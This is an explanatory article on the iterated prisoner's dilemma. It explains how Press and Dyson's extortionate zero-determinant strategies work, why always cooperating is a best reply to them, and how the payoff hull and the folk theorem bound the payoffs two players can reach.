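# Always cooperating as the best reply to an extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

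## What are a memory-one strategy and an extortioner?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it by presenting it as a story about two prisoners who must decide whether to testify against each other. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and can react to what has happened so far. Biologists and social scientists have long used this version to study how cooperation can arise between purely self-interested parties.

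In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computational scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described randomised rules that depend only on the previous round and guarantee their user the larger share of whatever the two players gain above the payoff for mutual defection. A player with such a rule is an extortioner. Most people who worked on the repeated game had assumed that no simple rule would let one player enforce an unfair share of the rewards. If the extortioner never changes the rule, the other player earns most by cooperating in every round, and the extortioner then earns even more.

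### The game and its payoffs

Call the players X and Y. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual numbers are R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1:

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
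|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | X 3, Y 3 | X 0, Y 5 |
| **X defects** | X 5, Y 0 | X 1, Y 1 |

The four possible outcomes of a round are CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's move written first, so CD means that X cooperated and Y defected.

In a single round, X does better by defecting whatever Y does. Defecting gets X 5 instead of 3 if Y cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Y defects. The same is true for Y, so both defect and get 1 each.

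Repetition can make cooperation the better choice because a player's move today can affect what the other player does tomorrow. Suppose Y cooperates at first and then copies X's previous move. If X defects once and then goes back to cooperating, X collects 5 and then 0, whereas two rounds of cooperation would have brought 6. If X defects for good, X collects 5 once and 1 in every later round, whereas cooperating would have brought 3 in every round. Cooperating is better for X in both comparisons, but if Y always defects, X can only lose by cooperating.

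If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it, because no later round can be affected. Their choices in the round before it then cannot change what happens in the last round, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, note that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the players know the number of rounds, and that cooperative solutions become feasible when they do not. Theorists usually take the extreme case, a game that never ends. Total payoffs would then grow without limit, so theorists use the average payoff per round. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, define this as the limit, as k grows, of a player's total payoff over the first k rounds divided by k.

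Most work on the repeated game adds two payoff conditions involving S + T, which is what the pair earns in total in a round where exactly one of them defects. If X and Y take turns defecting, one on odd rounds and the other on even rounds, each averages half of that sum, which is 2.5 with the usual numbers.

- **S + T < 2R** means that taking turns at defecting pays the pair less than steady mutual cooperation. With T = 7 in place of 5 the condition fails: turn-taking would earn each player 3.5, against 3 for cooperating. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, point out that alternation is then the best the two can do together.
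- **S + T > 2P** means that taking turns pays the pair more than steady mutual defection. With P = 2.8 it fails, since turn-taking still earns only 2.5 each. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, treat such a game as a prisoner's dilemma of a "more adversarial nature".

When both conditions hold, as they do for the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, the two players' total payoff is highest when both cooperate (6), lower when only one defects (5), and lowest when both defect (2).

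### A strategy as four probabilities

A strategy is a complete plan of play, and it can depend on everything that has happened since the first round. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, and an opening move. The opening move usually makes no difference in a very long game.

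Each player lists the four numbers in this order: both cooperated, only that player cooperated, only the other player cooperated, both defected. With X's move written first, the order is CC, CD, DC, DD for X. For Y it is CC, DC, CD, DD, because a round in which only Y cooperated is DC in this notation.

| Strategy | Probabilities of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always Defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
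| Tit for Tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Tit for Tat is the copying rule from the example above. It depends only on the other player's last move, so its first and third entries are 1 and the others are 0. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift treats 3 and 5 as good payoffs and 0 and 1 as bad ones. A player using it repeats their last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) observe in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that this amounts to cooperating exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round.

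All four of these contain only zeros and ones, so their users never choose at random. An entry between 0 and 1 means that the player randomises, and game theorists call such a strategy mixed. With an entry of 1/3, the player might roll a die each time the situation comes up and cooperate on a one or a two. A common mixed strategy is Generous Tit for Tat, which Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes as (1, x, 1, x), with x above 0. Its user always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability x after the other player defects.

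### Finding the long-run averages

Once both players have memory-one strategies, the last outcome fixes the chances of the next one. Say that after some outcome X cooperates with probability p and Y with probability q. The two choose independently, so the next round is CC with probability pq, CD with probability p(1 − q), DC with probability (1 − p)q, and DD with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Doing this for each of the four outcomes gives a four-by-four table of chances, which mathematicians call the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on where it is now. Apply the table again and again, and for most pairs of strategies the chances of the four outcomes stop changing. Those settled chances are also the shares of rounds that each outcome takes up in the long run. X's average payoff is then

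3 × (share of CC) + 0 × (share of CD) + 5 × (share of DC) + 1 × (share of DD),

and Y's is the same sum with the 0 and the 5 exchanged.

Suppose X plays Generous Tit for Tat with x = 1/3, that is (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), and Y always defects. Because Y never cooperates, only CD and DD can occur. X cooperates with probability 1/3 after either one, so from the second round on, a third of the rounds are CD and two thirds are DD. X averages (1/3) × 0 + (2/3) × 1 = 2/3, and Y averages (1/3) × 5 + (2/3) × 1 = 7/3. Because X forgives, X gets a third of a point less per round than under mutual defection, and Y gets four thirds more.

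For a few pairs of strategies, the long-run average payoff depends on the opening moves. Two Tit for Tat players who both open with cooperation stay at CC and average 3. If both open with defection, they stay at DD and average 1. If one cooperates and the other defects, they alternate between CD and DC forever and average 2.5. In this last case the probabilities of the next outcome never settle, but the average payoff does. Mirani and McAvoy note that this dependence on the opening moves arises only for certain combinations of zeros and ones in the strategies. It cannot arise when one player's four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, unless the other player uses (1, 1, 0, 0), the strategy of repeating one's own opening move forever.

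### Best replies

A best reply to a strategy of X is a strategy that earns Y the highest average payoff possible against it, regardless of whether X earns more or less than Y.

Against the earlier X, who plays (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), Always Defect earns Y 7/3 per round. Always Cooperate earns 3, because X always cooperates after Y cooperates and play settles at CC. No strategy earns more. A defection gains Y at most 2 in that round (5 instead of 3), but it lowers the chance that X cooperates in the next round from 1 to 1/3. X's cooperation is worth at least 3 to Y (3 instead of 0 if Y cooperates in that round, 5 instead of 1 if Y defects), so the expected loss is at least 2/3 × 3 = 2. Always Cooperate is therefore a best reply. Defecting every second round is another, since Y earns 5 and then 1 on average, which is again 3 per round, although X's average falls from 3 to about 2.17.

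Small changes in X's probabilities can change Y's best reply. If X forgave half of Y's defections instead of a third, Y would earn an average of 3.25 per round by defecting every second round, more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. If X's four probabilities are all equal, X ignores what Y does, so the single-round argument applies again. Wang and Lin prove that Always Defect is then a best reply.

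A best reply is a reply to a fixed strategy. X still reacts to Y from round to round, since the four probabilities depend on what Y did, but X does not choose new probabilities when Y adapts. If X might do that, Y could accept low payoffs for a while in the hope that X will switch to something fairer. Press and Dyson compare that situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. But if X has fixed the strategy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", Y gains nothing by holding out.

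### The extortioner

An extortioner is an X whose strategy forces the following relation between the two averages, whatever Y does:

X's average − P = χ × (Y's average − P), with χ greater than 1.

The extortion factor is written χ (chi). With χ = 3, X's gain above the mutual-defection payoff P is always three times Y's. P is a natural baseline because either player can secure an average of at least P by defecting in every round. With χ = 1, the two averages are equal, and Tit for Tat is a familiar strategy that achieves this. X enforces the relation by choosing the four probabilities suitably, whatever Y does.

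In Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge, Press recalled that the discovery began with a program that kept crashing as it searched for stable pairs of memory-one strategies. The crashes came at different points in the space of strategies, and Press eventually saw that the points all lay on one plane. The program was written on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is false against certain opponents. Press showed this to Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later. In the same exchange, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak wrote that they had already known of strategies that hold the other player's payoff at a chosen level, but not of the much larger family that enforces a linear relation between the two players'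 payoffs. Press and Dyson named these zero-determinant strategies, and extortioners are among them.

Press and Dyson give the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) as an example of an extortioner with χ = 3. X cooperates most of the time after both players cooperated, half the time after only X cooperated, about a quarter of the time after only Y cooperated, and never after both defected.

Suppose Y cooperates every time. Only CC and DC can then occur. From CC, X moves to DC with probability 2/13; from DC, X moves back with probability 7/26. If the game opens at CC, the chance of CC in the following rounds runs 0.85, 0.76, 0.71 and levels off at 7/11, about 0.64, the point where moves out of CC and moves back into it balance. The remaining 4/11 of rounds are DC. X averages (7/11) × 3 + (4/11) × 5 = 41/11, about 3.73, and Y averages (7/11) × 3 = 21/11, about 1.91. The same method gives the averages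 for other replies:

| Y's strategy | X's average | Y's average | X's gain above 1 | Y's gain above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Always Cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |

Against this X, Tit for Tat does no better than Always Defect. Sooner or later X defects, Y copies the defection, and play reaches DD and stays there. Shulman (2012) likens this outcome to a refused ultimatum in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

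In the last row, X defects in more than a third of the rounds and Y never does, yet no reply can earn Y an average above 1.91 against this strategy. Y can reduce X's gain only by reducing its own smaller gain. Always Cooperate is therefore a best reply to an exploiter, even though it is the strategy an exploiter would most like to meet. Press and Dyson showed that both averages peak when Y cooperates fully, under the usual condition that S + T is below 2R.

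## Which pairs of average payoffs can two players reach?

When Y always cooperates with the extortioner from the example above, X averages 3.73 and Y averages 1.91. Other strategies would give different averages, but some pairs are impossible whatever strategies the players use. For instance, the two players can't both average 4, because their payoffs in a round never add up to more than 6. The four outcomes of a single round determine the whole set of possible pairs, which is easy to draw.

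### The convex hull

Each round gives the players one of four pairs of payoffs. With X's payoff first, these are (R, R) after CC, (S, T) after CD, (T, S) after DC and (P, P) after DD. With the usual numbers, they are (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose ten rounds consist of four CC, one CD, three DC and two DD. X averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, and Y averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.9. Both sums use the same four shares, so (2.9, 1.9) is an average of the four single-round pairs, weighted by the share of rounds in which each outcome occurred.

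The weighted averages of two points fill the straight segment between them, and those of three points fill a triangle. For any set of points, they fill the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If you push a pin in at each point and let a rubber band snap tight around the pins, the hull is the band and everything inside it. Mirani and McAvoy give the hull of the four pairs as the set of all possible payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) observe in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* that the same holds for any repeated game.

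Nothing in this argument depends on how the players choose their moves. They may randomise, remember a thousand rounds or follow a plan they wrote down beforehand. After every round their averages so far form a point in the hull, and since the hull includes its own edges, averages that settle down must settle on a point in it. (They need not settle. If the players switch between blocks of CD and blocks of DC, each block ten times as long as the last, X's average so far swings between about 0.5 and 4.5 forever.)

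The players can also reach every point in the hull by taking turns among the outcomes in the right proportions. If they alternate between CC and DC, X averages 4 and Y averages 1.5. Points inside the hull can usually be reached in several ways. Alternating between CC and DD gives (2, 2), and so does cycling through CD, DC and DD, since each player then gets 0, 5 and 1 in some order. Some points need an irrational share of an outcome, such as DC in 1/√2 of the rounds and CC in the rest, and no repeating cycle produces that exactly. The players can still reach such a point by playing DC whenever its share so far is below the target and CC otherwise. After n rounds, the share is off by at most about 1/n, which shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

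Taking turns like this requires the players to agree on a schedule and keep to it. The folk theorem below addresses whether they would want to.

### The region for 3, 0, 5, 1 and its frontier

Put X's average on the horizontal axis and Y's on the vertical axis. The hull is a kite, symmetric about the diagonal on which the two averages are equal. Its lower left corner is (1, 1) and its upper right corner is (3, 3). Two long wings stretch out to (0, 5) at the upper left and (5, 0) at the lower right. Along each of the four edges only two outcomes occur, and one player makes the same move in every round:

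| Edge | Outcomes | Who never varies | Moving along the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) to (5, 0) | CC, DC | Y always cooperates | X gains 2, Y loses 3 |
| (3, 3) to (0, 5) | CC, CD | X always cooperates | X loses 3, Y gains 2 |
| (1, 1) to (5, 0) | DD, DC | X always defects | X gains 4, Y loses 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 5) | DD, CD | Y always defects | X loses 1, Y gains 4 |

The two edges that meet at (3, 3) make up the Pareto frontier, the set of pairs from which neither player can gain unless the other loses. From any point below it, some change of play would make both players better off.

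On the frontier, X can average more than 3 only if Y averages less than 3, and Y loses more than X gains. If both players have been cooperating in every round and X starts defecting in one round out of every hundred while Y goes on cooperating, X's average rises by 0.02 and Y's falls by 0.03. X gains 2 points for every 3 that Y loses all the way to (5, 0), so the total falls steadily from 6 to 5. In general, X gains T − R and Y loses R − S in each round that changes from CC to DC, so Y loses more than X gains exactly when S + T is below 2R.

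The extortioner and Always Cooperate average (41/11, 21/11), which lies on this edge, 4/11 of the way from (3, 3) to (5, 0). To reach any pair on the edge, Y must cooperate in practically every round, because a lasting share of CD or DD rounds would move the point into the interior.

### Two other shapes

The hull has four corners only if the players' total payoff is above S + T when both cooperate and below S + T when both defect. The usual numbers meet both conditions, so the points for mutual cooperation and mutual defection lie on opposite sides of the straight line through (S, T) and (T, S). If both points were on the same side, one of them would be inside the hull, which would be a triangle.

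| R, S, T, P | Position of S + T | Corners of the hull | Inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 5, 1 | between 2P and 2R | (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3), (0, 5) | none of the four |
| 3, 0, 7, 1 | above 2R | (1, 1), (7, 0), (0, 7) | mutual cooperation |
| 3, 0, 5, 2.8 | below 2P | (5, 0), (3, 3), (0, 5) | mutual defection |

With T = 7, the frontier is the straight line from (0, 7) to (7, 0). The payoffs add up to 7 everywhere on it, so X can take a larger share without lowering the total. Mutual cooperation lies below this line, while taking turns defecting leads to its midpoint. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, study a player who exploits a cooperating partner by defecting part of the time. They find that some arrangement with equal payoffs always yields a total at least as high. With S = 0, that arrangement is mutual cooperation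 when T is below 2R and taking turns defecting when T is above 2R.

With P = 2.8, the frontier is the same as in the usual game, but the lower boundary is now the edge between (0, 5) and (5, 0). Taking turns defecting therefore gives the pair the lowest total payoff they can reach. These changes also affect which reply is best against an extortioner.

### One round against many

Suppose the players meet only once, and each privately picks a probability of cooperating. Their expected payoffs are again weighted averages of the four pairs, but two probabilities now determine all four weights. This rules out some weightings, but not necessarily any points in the hull, because different weightings can give the same pair of payoffs.

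With the usual payoffs, two players who randomize independently in a single round can reach every pair of expected payoffs in the kite with corners (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). If X cooperates with a fixed probability p and Y's probability runs from 0 to 1, the pair moves along a straight segment from (1 − p, 1 + 4p), on the edge between (1, 1) and (0, 5), to (5 − 2p, 3p), on the edge between (5, 0) and (3, 3). As p rises from 0 to 1, this segment sweeps across the whole kite, from the lower edge between (1, 1) and (5, 0) to the upper edge between (0, 5) and (3, 3). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the players can reach every pair whenever (R, R) and (P, P) lie on opposite sides of the line through (S, T) and (T, S). Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, notes this for the payoffs 4, 0, 5, 1. So in the standard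 game repetition adds no new pairs of payoffs, but it gives the players reasons to stick to some of them, since in a single round each would always rather defect.

In the triangular cases, independent choices cannot reach every point in the hull. Take T = 7 and the point (3.5, 3.5), halfway along the edge between (0, 7) and (7, 0). To reach it, the players need CD half the time and DC the other half. If each player independently sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, CC and DD will also happen. The best equal pair they can reach this way is about (3.08, 3.08), when each cooperates with probability 5/6. This is slightly better than mutual cooperation and clearly worse than taking turns. The boundary of the one-round region bends inward there. Tu and Juang (2017), in *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points*, mention that in other games such a region can look like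 a sharp boomerang. They also prove that the corners of the hull always belong to the one-round region, because players can reach a corner by each choosing one move with certainty.

A shared signal lets the players reach the remaining pairs of average payoffs. In *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2004) has the players toss one coin that both can see, and play CD on heads and DC on tails. With T = 7, each expects 3.5 in a single round. In a repeated game the players don't need a coin, because they can use the round number as their signal. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) use this in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, where they replace a shared random device with a sequence of outcomes, each appearing as often as the device would have chosen it.

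The average payoffs that players can reach can depend on the number of rounds. Sorin gives a game in which the players reach (1/2, 1/2) over two rounds by taking turns, but cannot reach it over three, because three rounds do not divide evenly. The same happens at (3.5, 3.5) in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 7. As the game gets longer, the gaps between reachable pairs shrink to zero, and in the endless game the players can reach every pair in the hull.

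### What each player can guarantee

Two selfish players would not accept every pair in the hull, since each can get at least P by always defecting. Neither can guarantee more, because an opponent who always defects leaves only P or S to choose from. P is therefore each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold someone who replies as well as possible.

With the usual payoffs, requiring at least 1 for each player cuts off the kite's two outer tips. This leaves a smaller kite with corners (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3), which covers two thirds of the original area. At the corner (13/3, 1), X gets the most possible while Y still gets P. The players reach it with CC in a third of the rounds and DC in the other two thirds, which gives X (1/3) × 3 + (2/3) × 5 = 13/3, about 4.33, and Y (1/3) × 3 = 1. X's maximum depends heavily on the payoffs. With T =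 7 the corresponding corner is (6, 1), while with P = 2.8 it is about (3.13, 2.8), where X gets barely more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Babajanyan and colleagues arrive at this corner from a one-round game in which one player, the leader, announces in advance how they will respond to the other's move. The leader answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation by cooperating with a stated probability. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, a probability just above 1/3 makes cooperation the better choice for the follower. The follower then expects slightly more than 1, and the leader slightly less than 13/3. At exactly 1/3 the follower gains nothing by cooperating, so the leader can approach the corner but can't rely on reaching it.

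### The folk theorem

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. By the folk theorem, when the players of a repeated game care only about long-run averages, every pair of payoffs in the hull that gives each player at least the minimax payoff is the result of some equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose the players agree on a schedule of moves that produces the pair they want, and each threatens to defect forever if the other ever departs from it. A player who departs gains once, which doesn't change an endless average, and afterward averages at most P. So neither player has a reason to depart. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat is also credible, because when one player defects forever, the other can do no better than defect as well.

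If the players are impatient, the one-off gain counts for something. Let a payoff one round later be worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is a number below 1 called the discount factor. (A chance δ that the game goes on for another round has the same effect.) Fudenberg and Maskin show that a pair giving both players strictly more than the minimax payoff is still an equilibrium outcome if δ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the arrangement. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 and the threat of permanent defection:

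- **Mutual cooperation** holds if δ is at least 1/2. Defecting gains a player 2 points now and costs 2 points in every later round.
- **Taking turns defecting** holds if δ is at least 1/4. The player whose turn it is to be exploited would gain only 1 point by defecting, and would lose the prospect of 5 in the next round.
- **Alternating between CC and DC**, which gives X about 4 and Y about 1.5, needs a δ of at least 0.84. Y's temptation is strongest in the CC rounds. Defecting there pays 5 instead of 3, and what Y gives up is a future of 0, 3, 0, 3, which is not much better than 1 in every round.

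The closer a pair is to the corner (13/3, 1), the less Y would lose from a return to mutual defection, and the more patience the arrangement requires. Babajanyan and colleagues point out that a follower with little to lose can also more easily punish a leader who breaks a promise. At (4, 1.5), returning to mutual defection lowers Y's payoff by half a point per round and X's by 3 points.

The theorem does not help predict which pair two players will reach. Mutual cooperation, mutual defection and an outcome close to (13/3, 1) are all equilibrium outcomes for patient players, and Slantchev finds it troubling that game theory has no way to choose among them. If one player commits to a fixed strategy, the other can reach only a smaller region of the hull, which is a line segment when the fixed strategy is extortionate.

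## How can one player force a fixed relation between the two payoffs?

X can enforce a linear relation between the two payoffs whatever Y is trying to do, as Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) point out in *Partners or rivals?*. The threats behind the folk theorem, by contrast, work only if Y wants a high payoff. If Y doesn't mind earning 1 in every round, X's threat of permanent defection changes nothing. X can enforce the relation because X's chance of cooperating can't keep rising or keep falling throughout a long game, and X can tie its rises and falls to the payoffs.

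### Why X's changes average to zero

Write 1 for a round in which X cooperates and 0 for a round in which X defects. X's strategy (p1, p2, p3, p4) then fixes how much X's chance of cooperating changes after each outcome:

| Last outcome | X's move | Chance that X cooperates next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | p1 | p1 − 1 |
| CD | 1 | p2 | p2 − 1 |
| DC | 0 | p3 | p3 |
| DD | 0 | p4 | p4 |

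Average over everything that could happen in the game. The change after round 1 is X's chance of cooperating in round 2 minus its chance of cooperating in round 1. The change after round 2 is the chance for round 3 minus the chance for round 2, and so on. When the changes over n rounds are added up, everything cancels except X's chance of cooperating in round n + 1 minus its chance in round 1. Both are probabilities, so the total lies between −1 and 1 even after a million rounds, and dividing by n leaves something that shrinks to zero. In the long run, therefore,

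(share of CC) × (p1 − 1) + (share of CD) × (p2 − 1) + (share of DC) × p3 + (share of DD) × p4 = 0.

When the extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) plays against Always Cooperate, the long-run outcome is CC in 7/11 of the rounds and DC in 4/11. The equation then gives 7/11 × (−2/13) + 4/11 × 7/26 = 0.

The equation does not contain Y's strategy. Y has a lot of influence over the four shares, but they satisfy the equation however Y plays, even if Y remembers the whole game or switches strategies halfway through. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, takes the proof from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund and calls it "remarkably simple". Later writers usually call the result Akin's lemma.

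### From changes to payoffs

An extortioner with χ = 3 wants to gain three times as much above P as Y does. For a single round, subtract three times Y's gain from X's gain and call the result X's lead. A negative lead means that the round left X short of the target. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1:

| Outcome | X's gain | Y's gain | X's lead | Lead × 1/26 | X's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
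| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | p1 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | p2 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | p3 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p4 = 0 |

X chooses the four probabilities so that the change after each outcome equals the lead times a fixed positive number φ (phi), here 1/26. Because the changes average to zero, the lead does too, which puts the average payoffs on the extortion line. In effect, X cooperates less after rounds that left it short of the target and more after rounds that put it ahead.

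The same steps with general payoffs give Press and Dyson's extortion formula:

- p1 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)
- p2 = 1 − φ[χ(T − P) + (P − S)]
- p3 = φ[χ(P − S) + (T − P)]
- p4 = 0

With 3, 0, 5, 1 this becomes (1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0).

The last entry, p4, is X's chance of cooperating after mutual defection, and it must be zero. Mutual defection gives both players exactly P, so the lead is zero and X's chance of cooperating must not change from the previous round, when X defected. If p4 were above zero, X would sometimes cooperate against Always Defect, getting 0 while Y got 5, and would average less than P while Y averaged more. X's chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation, p1, must be below 1. Mutual cooperation gives both players the same gain over P, but an extortioner needs a larger gain than Y's, so X has to defect after some of those rounds.

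A simpler way for X to try to exploit Y is to play Tit for Tat but sometimes defect after Y cooperates. This forces a linear relation between the payoffs only when S + T = R + P, which means that defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the other does. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, simulated such mixtures of Tit for Tat and Always Defect against 10,000 randomly chosen opponents. With R, S, T, P = 1, −1, 2, 0, the payoff pairs for each mixture fell on a line. In that game, X is an extortioner with χ = 3 if it cooperates with probability 5/7 after Y cooperates and never after Y defects. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5, 1, the payoff pairs spread over a two-dimensional region. Defecting then gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so to force a line X's response has to depend on its own last move as well as on Y's.

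X also has to know both players' payoffs, or be able to work them out from the two moves. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, study players who lose a private amount of payoff when they act against their own values. X can't see Y's values, so the same two moves can leave Y with different payoffs, and X can't adjust its play to match them. They prove that no strategy forces an exact linear relation between the average payoffs in this game. Under certain conditions on the losses, X can still keep a weighted sum of the two averages above or below a chosen level.

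### What φ does

With χ = 3, X can use any φ above 0 and up to 1/13, where p2 reaches zero. Press and Dyson took the midpoint. All these values force the same line:

| φ | X's strategy |
|---|---|
| 1/13 | (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) |
| 1/26 | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) |
| 1/260 | (0.985, 0.95, 0.027, 0) |

As φ shrinks, the strategy approaches (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats X's own last move. The strategy in the middle row is an equal mixture of (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so X could play it by tossing a coin before each round to choose between them. At φ = 0, X always repeats its last move and forces no relation between the payoffs.

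A small φ mainly slows the approach to the long-run shares of the outcomes. Against a Y who always cooperates, the distance from those shares halves about every 1.3 rounds when φ = 1/26, and about every 16 rounds when φ = 1/260. φ can also affect where on the line the average payoffs settle. If Y cooperates in every second round, the average payoffs are about 2.62 for X and 1.54 for Y with φ = 1/26, and about 2.73 and 1.58 with φ = 1/13. In both cases X's gain above 1 is three times Y's.

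### The determinant

Press and Dyson derived the line in a different way, using a determinant, and the name "zero-determinant" comes from their method. A determinant is a number computed from a square table of numbers, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another.

They started from the four-by-four table of chances that leads from one round's outcome to the next. One more round leaves the long-run shares unchanged, and a standard rule of linear algebra turns that condition into a formula for the shares in terms of determinants. Adding the table's first column to its second and third does not affect these determinants, and it leaves one column that depends only on X and another that depends only on Y:

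| Outcome | Both | X only | Y only | Any four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p1q1 − 1 | p1 − 1 | q1 − 1 | f1 |
| CD | p2q3 | p2 − 1 | q3 | f2 |
| DC | p3q2 | p3 | q2 − 1 | f3 |
| DD | p4q4 | p4 | q4 | f4 |

Here q1 to q4 are Y's probabilities, with the outcomes listed from Y's point of view. The determinant of this table, D(f), equals f1 × (share of CC) + f2 × (share of CD) + f3 × (share of DC) + f4 × (share of DD), up to a factor that does not depend on f. X's average payoff is the determinant with X's four payoffs in the last column, divided by the determinant with four ones there.

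For (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) against Always Cooperate, D(f) = −(7f1 + 4f3)/26. Setting f to X's payoffs and dividing by D(1, 1, 1, 1) gives X an average payoff of (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, the same as the average found earlier by balancing moves into and out of CC.

When the last column holds X's four leads, −4, −13, 7 and 0, it is 26 times the "X only" column. Because one column is a multiple of another, the determinant is zero whatever Y's column contains, so the average lead is zero.

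Unlike the averaging argument, this method gives both players' average payoffs for almost any pair of memory-one strategies. But it requires both players to use memory-one strategies, so Press and Dyson needed a separate argument to cover a Y with a longer memory. The division also fails when the averages depend on the opening moves, as they do for two Tit for Tat players, because the determinant with four ones is then zero too.

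### Which lines X can force

Nothing in the averaging argument ties the line to P. X can replace P with another baseline K and force

X's average − K = χ × (Y's average − K).

The line crosses the diagonal at (K, K). After CC the lead is −(χ − 1)(R − K), which can't be positive because X's chance of cooperating can't rise above 1. After DD it is (χ − 1)(K − P), which can't be negative. K must therefore lie between P and R when χ is above 1. Chen and colleagues treat all these strategies as one family with three parameters, K, χ and φ.

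| Kind of line | Relation | Example for 3, 0, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate (K = P) | X − 1 = 3 × (Y − 1) | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) |
| In between (K = 2) | X − 2 = 3 × (Y − 2) | (10/11, 1/2, 9/22, 1/11) |
| Generous (K = R) | X − 3 = 3 × (Y − 3) | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) |
| Fair (χ = 1) | X = Y | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Equalizer | Y = 2 | (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) |

On a generous line, X falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by χ times as much as Y does. For example, against Always Defect, the generous X in the table averages 9/13 and Y averages 29/13, so X falls short by 30/13 and Y by 10/13, which gives χ = 3. X never does better than Y, and Y can reach 3 only if X does, so Y has a reason to cooperate.

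Setting χ = 1 gives the fair case, in which both players get the same average payoff. The baseline drops out of the relation, and the lead is X's payoff minus Y's, which is −5 after CD, 5 after DC and 0 otherwise. Taking φ = 1/5 gives Tit for Tat, and smaller positive values give less responsive strategies such as (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

X can fix Y's average payoff at a value K, whatever Y does, by using an equalizer strategy. This strategy changes X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next in proportion to K minus Y's payoff. Against the equalizer in the table, Always Cooperate gets 3 in two thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, while Always Defect gets 5 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest, so both average 2.

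Equalizers appeared in print 15 years before Press and Dyson's paper. In *Equal pay for all prisoners* (1997), Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund showed that simple strategies can give every opponent the same payoff. The report version, *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997), uses the name "equalizers".

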